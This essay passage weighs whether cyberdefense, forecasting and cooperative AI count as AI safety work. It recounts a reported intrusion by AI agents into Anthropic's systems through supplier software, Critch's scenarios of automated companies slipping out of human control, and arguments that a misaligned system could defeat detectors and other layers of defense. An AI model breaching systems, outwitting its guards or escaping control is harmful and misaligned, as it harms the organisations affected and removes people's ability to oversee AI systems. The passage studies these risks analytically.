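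An intrusion in October 2026 tested the beginning of this route. Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, sent AI agents to look for weaknesses at Anthropic under Anthropic's program for outside testers. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through third-party software of the kind companies use for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

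Anthropic says the agents never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. They did reach some business contact details and basic account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The intrusion therefore stopped well short of stealing a model, which would have been a step towards catastrophe.

According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the supplier's. If so, the intruders got as far as they did because of a weak part that Anthropic had not built, as one would expect from the argument from safety engineering. But other layers of defense worked, since Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and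 the company cut off access the same day.

The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the intrusion's importance for national security and of not disclosing all its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the *Washington Post*. According to 凤凰网, he thinks the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, although every company finds this difficult.

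Managing suppliers is ordinary security work. The intrusion is good evidence that attackers can get around a developer's best defenses, so it supports counting security at AI companies as AI safety work. It is much weaker evidence for counting the machine learning research on cyberdefense that the 2021 agenda proposed.

### A misjudged crisis and a locked conflict

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, an existential safety researcher, describes a possible route to catastrophe that bears on forecasting research. Two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, and each publicly instructs a team of people to retaliate with full force if the system reports an attack. One of the systems malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. The team believes the report and retaliates, and the war kills everyone.

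An advisory system could help such a team by supplying base rates. If the detector raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days, and the other country attacks once every 100,000 days, then about 100 of every 101 alarms are false. An officer who knew this might wait for a second source of information. But the officer would have to get the advice within minutes and disobey a public order meant to leave no room for hesitation. Critch grants that more reliable detectors would make the accident less likely, but he counts the practice of answering threats with threats as an equally essential cause, and better forecasts would not end that practice.

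Cooperative AI research addresses catastrophes that can happen without any AI system malfunctioning or having the wrong goal, because the systems are bad at bargaining. For example, two governments might hand much of their military planning to AI systems that really do try to protect them. Each system concludes that the best deterrent is a commitment to retaliate automatically, and honestly recommends it, but misjudges how the other side will react. A border incident then triggers both commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for either government to stop it.

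One reply is that a system good enough to run an army should be good enough to foresee the war and warn against it. That is probably true of a system good at everything, but a government may have seen its system excel at logistics and assumed it was equally good at deterrence. The government would discover its mistake before a crisis only if someone tested how such agents behave in disputes with one another, which is one of the main things cooperative AI researchers do.

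AI systems are among the causes on all three routes, so the objection that the danger has nothing to do with AI doesn't apply. But these are only stories, and they don't show how likely any of the routes is.

### Critch's case that alignment is not enough

Critch doubts that solving alignment would prevent most catastrophes. In comments on his post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he attributed the largest share of the risk to problems other than misaligned individual systems. He explains in the post that alignment research usually deals with one person and one AI system, whereas the world will contain many of both.

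He scored ten research areas out of ten for how much they help existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. Six of them show the pattern:

| Research area | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Accountability (making AI developers and systems answerable) | 8 |
| Interpretability | 8 |
| Computational social choice (how algorithms can combine many people's preferences) | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several agents together) | 2 |
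| Preference learning (inferring what a person wants) | 1 |
| Robustness to changing conditions | 1 |

Critch thinks computer scientists help most by solving technical problems before governments need the solutions. If nobody knows how to comply with a proposed rule, a company can easily dismiss it as impossible, but that becomes much harder once researchers have published a method.

Critch's scores give the three strands less support than one might expect from a leading advocate of looking beyond alignment. His list omits cyberdefense and forecasting. Multi-agent training scores only two because he expects companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast machines that could endanger people. He makes a partial exception for methods that help competing agents from different developers cooperate. These might prevent destructive conflicts, but they could also help machines cooperate in ways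 that shut people out.

An earlier work, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* by Critch and Krueger (2020), examined 29 research directions and discussed possible harmful side effects of each. It also introduced the term "prepotent" for AI that transforms the world and that people could not turn off, or could turn off only with great difficulty, even if they coordinated. Prepotent AI doesn't have to match people at every task.

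The main story in Critch's 2021 post describes how catastrophe might come about without a superintelligence. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and companies without it fall behind. Automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, faster than banks and regulators can follow. People enjoy cheap goods and see little to complain about. By the time they realize the companies are no longer serving them, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, and humanity dies out.

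Critch thinks competitive pressure drives this story whichever company takes each step. He compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it matters little who leads. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to stay away. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's system might change little if its competitors carried on. He considers work on individual systems and work on the pressures between them complementary, and arguably both necessary.

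### Christiano's answers

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, replied to both posts. In 2020 he pointed out that aligned AI could work through existing institutions. A company or a government could use an aligned system just as a person could, and systems representing different people could deal with one another in markets and democracies. He asked Critch which remaining risks technical research could reduce.

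Christiano agreed that institutions would need to improve. He called improving them directly one of the most important things anyone could do for the world, but expected that most of this work "will most likely not look like AI research". He also favored making AI better at the particular tasks that help guide society, and ranked this among the most important kinds of research besides alignment. This suggestion fits the forecasting strand quite well. An alignment researcher can therefore deny that institutional reform is AI research and still value AI tools for better decisions.

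Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant is like "turning up the volume" on individual agency, which doesn't necessarily make society healthier. He wanted outsiders to be able to see how AI systems work and whether they are fair, so that the systems fit into society from the start.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what reliability research achieves. Critch assumed that companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so better methods mostly bring the release date forward. Christiano thought that companies trade reliability against speed and other qualities, so better methods make products more reliable. Critch's reasoning could also apply to cyberdefense. If governments tolerate the release of dangerous models as soon as networks seem secure enough, better defenses would lead to earlier release and improve safety little.

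In reply to the story of the automated companies, Christiano asked why an aligned system in charge of a company would not simply tell the directors what was happening. In his view, a system that keeps its directors satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. Critch responded that alignment comes in degrees. The directors themselves order the system to consult them less often, because consultation is slow and competitors have already reduced it. Each board wishes that all the boards would stop, but they never manage to agree to do so.

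Part of this dispute is about words, since Christiano would call a system misaligned that Critch would call fairly well aligned. The rest is about how much a company would lose by continuing to look after people. Christiano thinks it would lose very little. Suppose two equally rich groups grow in proportion to the share of income they reinvest, and one reinvests 99 percent while the other reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs. By the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold, so it has fallen behind but is far from extinct. Critch replies that small advantages add up before anyone notices them, and that other countries will imitate whichever one is pulling ahead.

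If Christiano is right about the cost, alignment would remove most of the danger in the story, because honest systems would warn their owners, who could act on the warnings without giving up too much. Governments would get the same warnings, and a few large ones could probably force a slowdown. If Critch is right, each owner would still have a reason to carry on despite the warnings. Research on how companies and countries can reach binding agreements would then be very valuable, whether or not anyone calls it AI safety.

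The exchange does not settle the matter, but Christiano's question about what the systems would report to their owners raises a serious problem for the story as Critch wrote it. The problem is smaller for the military story, because the systems in it report everything to their governments and are simply mistaken.

### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explained more fully how people might slowly lose control without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep those workers healthy and educated. If most of its income came from AI companies, that reason would weaken, much as it can in countries that rely on oil revenue. Companies that no longer needed employees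 could also use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to regain influence.

Someone who agrees with Christiano would reply that people with aligned AI would notice the decline and could use their votes, savings and advisers to resist it. People also protect many who do no paid work, including children and the retired. Kulveit and colleagues reasonably respond that votes and property are worth something only while institutions respect them, and that today's pensioners live among workers whom their governments still need. But this response depends on AI replacing nearly all useful human work before people adapt their institutions, and how fast that would happen is uncertain.

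Even if the argument is correct, it gives little reason to count cyberdefense as AI safety work, since a country could lose control in this way with perfectly secure computers. Forecasting could help track how much influence people retain, and agents that bargain well on behalf of ordinary people might help them keep some of it. Changes to taxes, ownership and voting seem more directly relevant, but they are not part of any of the three strands.

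Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk fits the strands better. Her *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

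In the risk equation, these harms reduce the ability to cope. If five of them each reduced it by 20 percent, about a third would remain (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the risk from an unrelated shock would roughly triple. Stopping any one of the five would lower that risk, so cyberdefense and better decisions can both help.

The calculation assumes that nothing recovers between one harm and the next, but companies often improve their security after an attack, and voters sometimes replace a government that has handled a crisis badly. Critics can also question whether the risk is "existential", since societies have rebuilt after terrible wars and epidemics. The idea of accumulative risk gives a good reason to care about moderate harms, but it is hard to test because almost any harm could be one of the many that weaken a society.

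### Whether the argument proves too much

That difficulty affects the whole reply. If reducing any indirect cause of an AI catastrophe is AI safety research, then diplomacy counts, because it makes the military stories less likely. Education counts too, because the operator at the waterworks had to be taught to read a gauge, and better-educated voters may choose leaders who regulate AI more wisely. A definition this broad is of little use to a student choosing a course or a foundation deciding what to fund.

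Defenders could accept this result and say that everyone who lowers the risk is doing safety work. But then "cyberdefense is AI safety" would mean only that cyberdefense is useful, and would no longer support the argument they wanted to make.

Other fields don't include all research on the contributing causes of the problems they study. Every fire needs oxygen, but chemists who study the atmosphere aren't doing fire safety research. Economists who study cigarette taxes may save more lives than many cancer specialists, because higher taxes prevent lung cancer, but they aren't oncologists. The fourth step of the argument confuses what matters for preventing an accident with what belongs to the study of it, so it is false as it stands.

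The step may be repairable, because safety engineers look broadly at the causes of accidents without treating all of society as their subject. They first choose a system and the losses they want to prevent. Hendrycks and Mazeika also reproduce a simplified version of Leveson's diagram of a control structure, which maps how the parts of an organization and its surroundings govern an operation. At the waterworks, the managers, the regulator and the alarm belong in such a diagram, because each can constrain the agent or is supposed to report on it. The operator's old school is also a cause of what happened, but it does not belong in the diagram because it does neither.

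### Whether systemic defenses could hold

Another objection is that systemic work, though it counts as AI safety, would not help when it matters most. An AI system far more capable than people could get past any detector, outwit any adviser and win any negotiation. On this view, safety depends entirely on whether the system has the right goals, so alignment is the bottleneck.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use a measure that makes the objection more exact. If something succeeds with probability p, it has

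k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Critch measures safety in "nines of reliability". A success rate of 90 percent is one nine, and 99.99 percent is four. Critch calculates that if people repeated a risky operation with AI a million times, each repetition would have to be 99.99994 percent safe, or about 6.2 nines, for them to be just 55 percent sure that none would end in disaster.

Layers of defense make such figures look attainable. If alignment fails once in 10,000 operations and other defenses stop 99 of every 100 failures, a disaster occurs once in a million operations, which is six nines of reliability. The chance of getting through a million operations without a disaster is then about 37 percent, compared with practically zero if alignment were the only defense.

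But the nines add up only if the layers fail independently. A misaligned system that is much better at hacking than its guards will almost always defeat the second layer when the first has failed, so the total stays at four nines. In the risk equation, the system's ability raises both the hazard and everyone else's vulnerability.

AISI's Zero Energy tests make this worry concrete. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports a more striking claim by Senator Mark Warner, who told a hearing that an AI tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Warner attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency, but the agency declined to comment, so the extent of the break-ins is uncertain. The tests on these systems were a joint effort by Anthropic and US agencies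 to find weaknesses, and the agencies presumably learned what to repair. Still, if 2026 models can do this to systems that governments guard closely, ordinary defenses seem unlikely to stop a far more capable system.

Defenders have three reasonable responses, though none fully removes the difficulty. The first is that a defense doesn't have to be perfect. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that closing vulnerabilities makes attacks harder, which can deter or weaken even a powerful AI adversary. This is plausible for an AI that has limited time and computing power and is trying to avoid discovery, but less so for one with ample time and computing power.

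A second response concerns timing. Systems slightly better than their guards will probably come before systems that are vastly better, and developers could learn a great deal from a misaligned one that they caught. Defenses also take years to build. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense estimating that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They give the example of the internet, which still has problems because its protocols were designed without security in mind.

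The remaining response is that the objection applies only to catastrophes caused by a misaligned system. A thief who retrains a stolen model has human abilities and a human goal, and better alignment of the original model would not have helped. Alignment may therefore be the bottleneck for preventing one kind of catastrophe and security for another. How to divide money between them depends on which kind is more likely, and people who expect AI to become vastly more capable than people within a few years have good reason to put most of it into alignment. But even if alignment deserves priority, other work can still count as AI safety, just as seat belt research is car safety even when brakes need more work.

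### Possible limits

A defender who wants to keep the systems argument without admitting schoolteachers has to add a limit. One option is to require a stated path, a specific argument that the research reduces some harm from AI. Another is to require a large effect on the risk. A third is to require expertise in AI. They sort some examples differently:

| Work | Stated path through AI | Large effect on AI risk | Needs AI expertise |
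|---|---|---|---|
| Securing an AI developer's business software | Yes | Possibly | Little |
| Testing how military AI agents handle disputes | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Advising leaders on alarms from an AI detector | Yes | Possibly | Some |
| Negotiating a treaty on AI weapons | Yes | Possibly very large | Some |
| General diplomacy | Only a long one | Possibly very large | No |
| Teaching science in schools | Only a long one | Unknown | No |
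| Building a model that finds tumors | No | No | Yes |

Requiring a large effect is the least satisfactory test, though effect size is a good guide to funding. General diplomacy might pass the test while a failed alignment project would not, and nobody could classify a project until its results were known.

Requiring expertise in AI excludes diplomats and teachers, and it fits Christiano's view that computer scientists are not the best people to improve institutions. But it would also exclude much of the supplier management that would have kept Cathedral's agents out of Anthropic's systems, and it would not by itself exclude the tumor model. The requirement makes more sense for a machine learning conference, which needs papers its reviewers can judge, than as a boundary for AI safety.

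Asking researchers to state a path from their work to reduced risk works better, and Hendrycks and Mazeika already ask for something close to this. But a determined author can describe such a path from almost anything. The control structure could be used to tighten the requirement. Research would count if it improves a part of the structure that constrains an AI system or that the system could directly damage, and if the researchers would have to do the work differently if the structure contained no AI. The treaty on AI weapons and the tests of military agents meet both conditions, but general diplomacy and an election forecaster do not.

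Supplier management at an AI company easily passes the first half of this test, because the suppliers' software is connected to systems that hold a dangerous model. It passes the second half only in part, because any company should check its suppliers. But a company whose model weights could help someone start an epidemic has to plan for much more determined thieves when it checks them, and perhaps avoid some kinds of software altogether.
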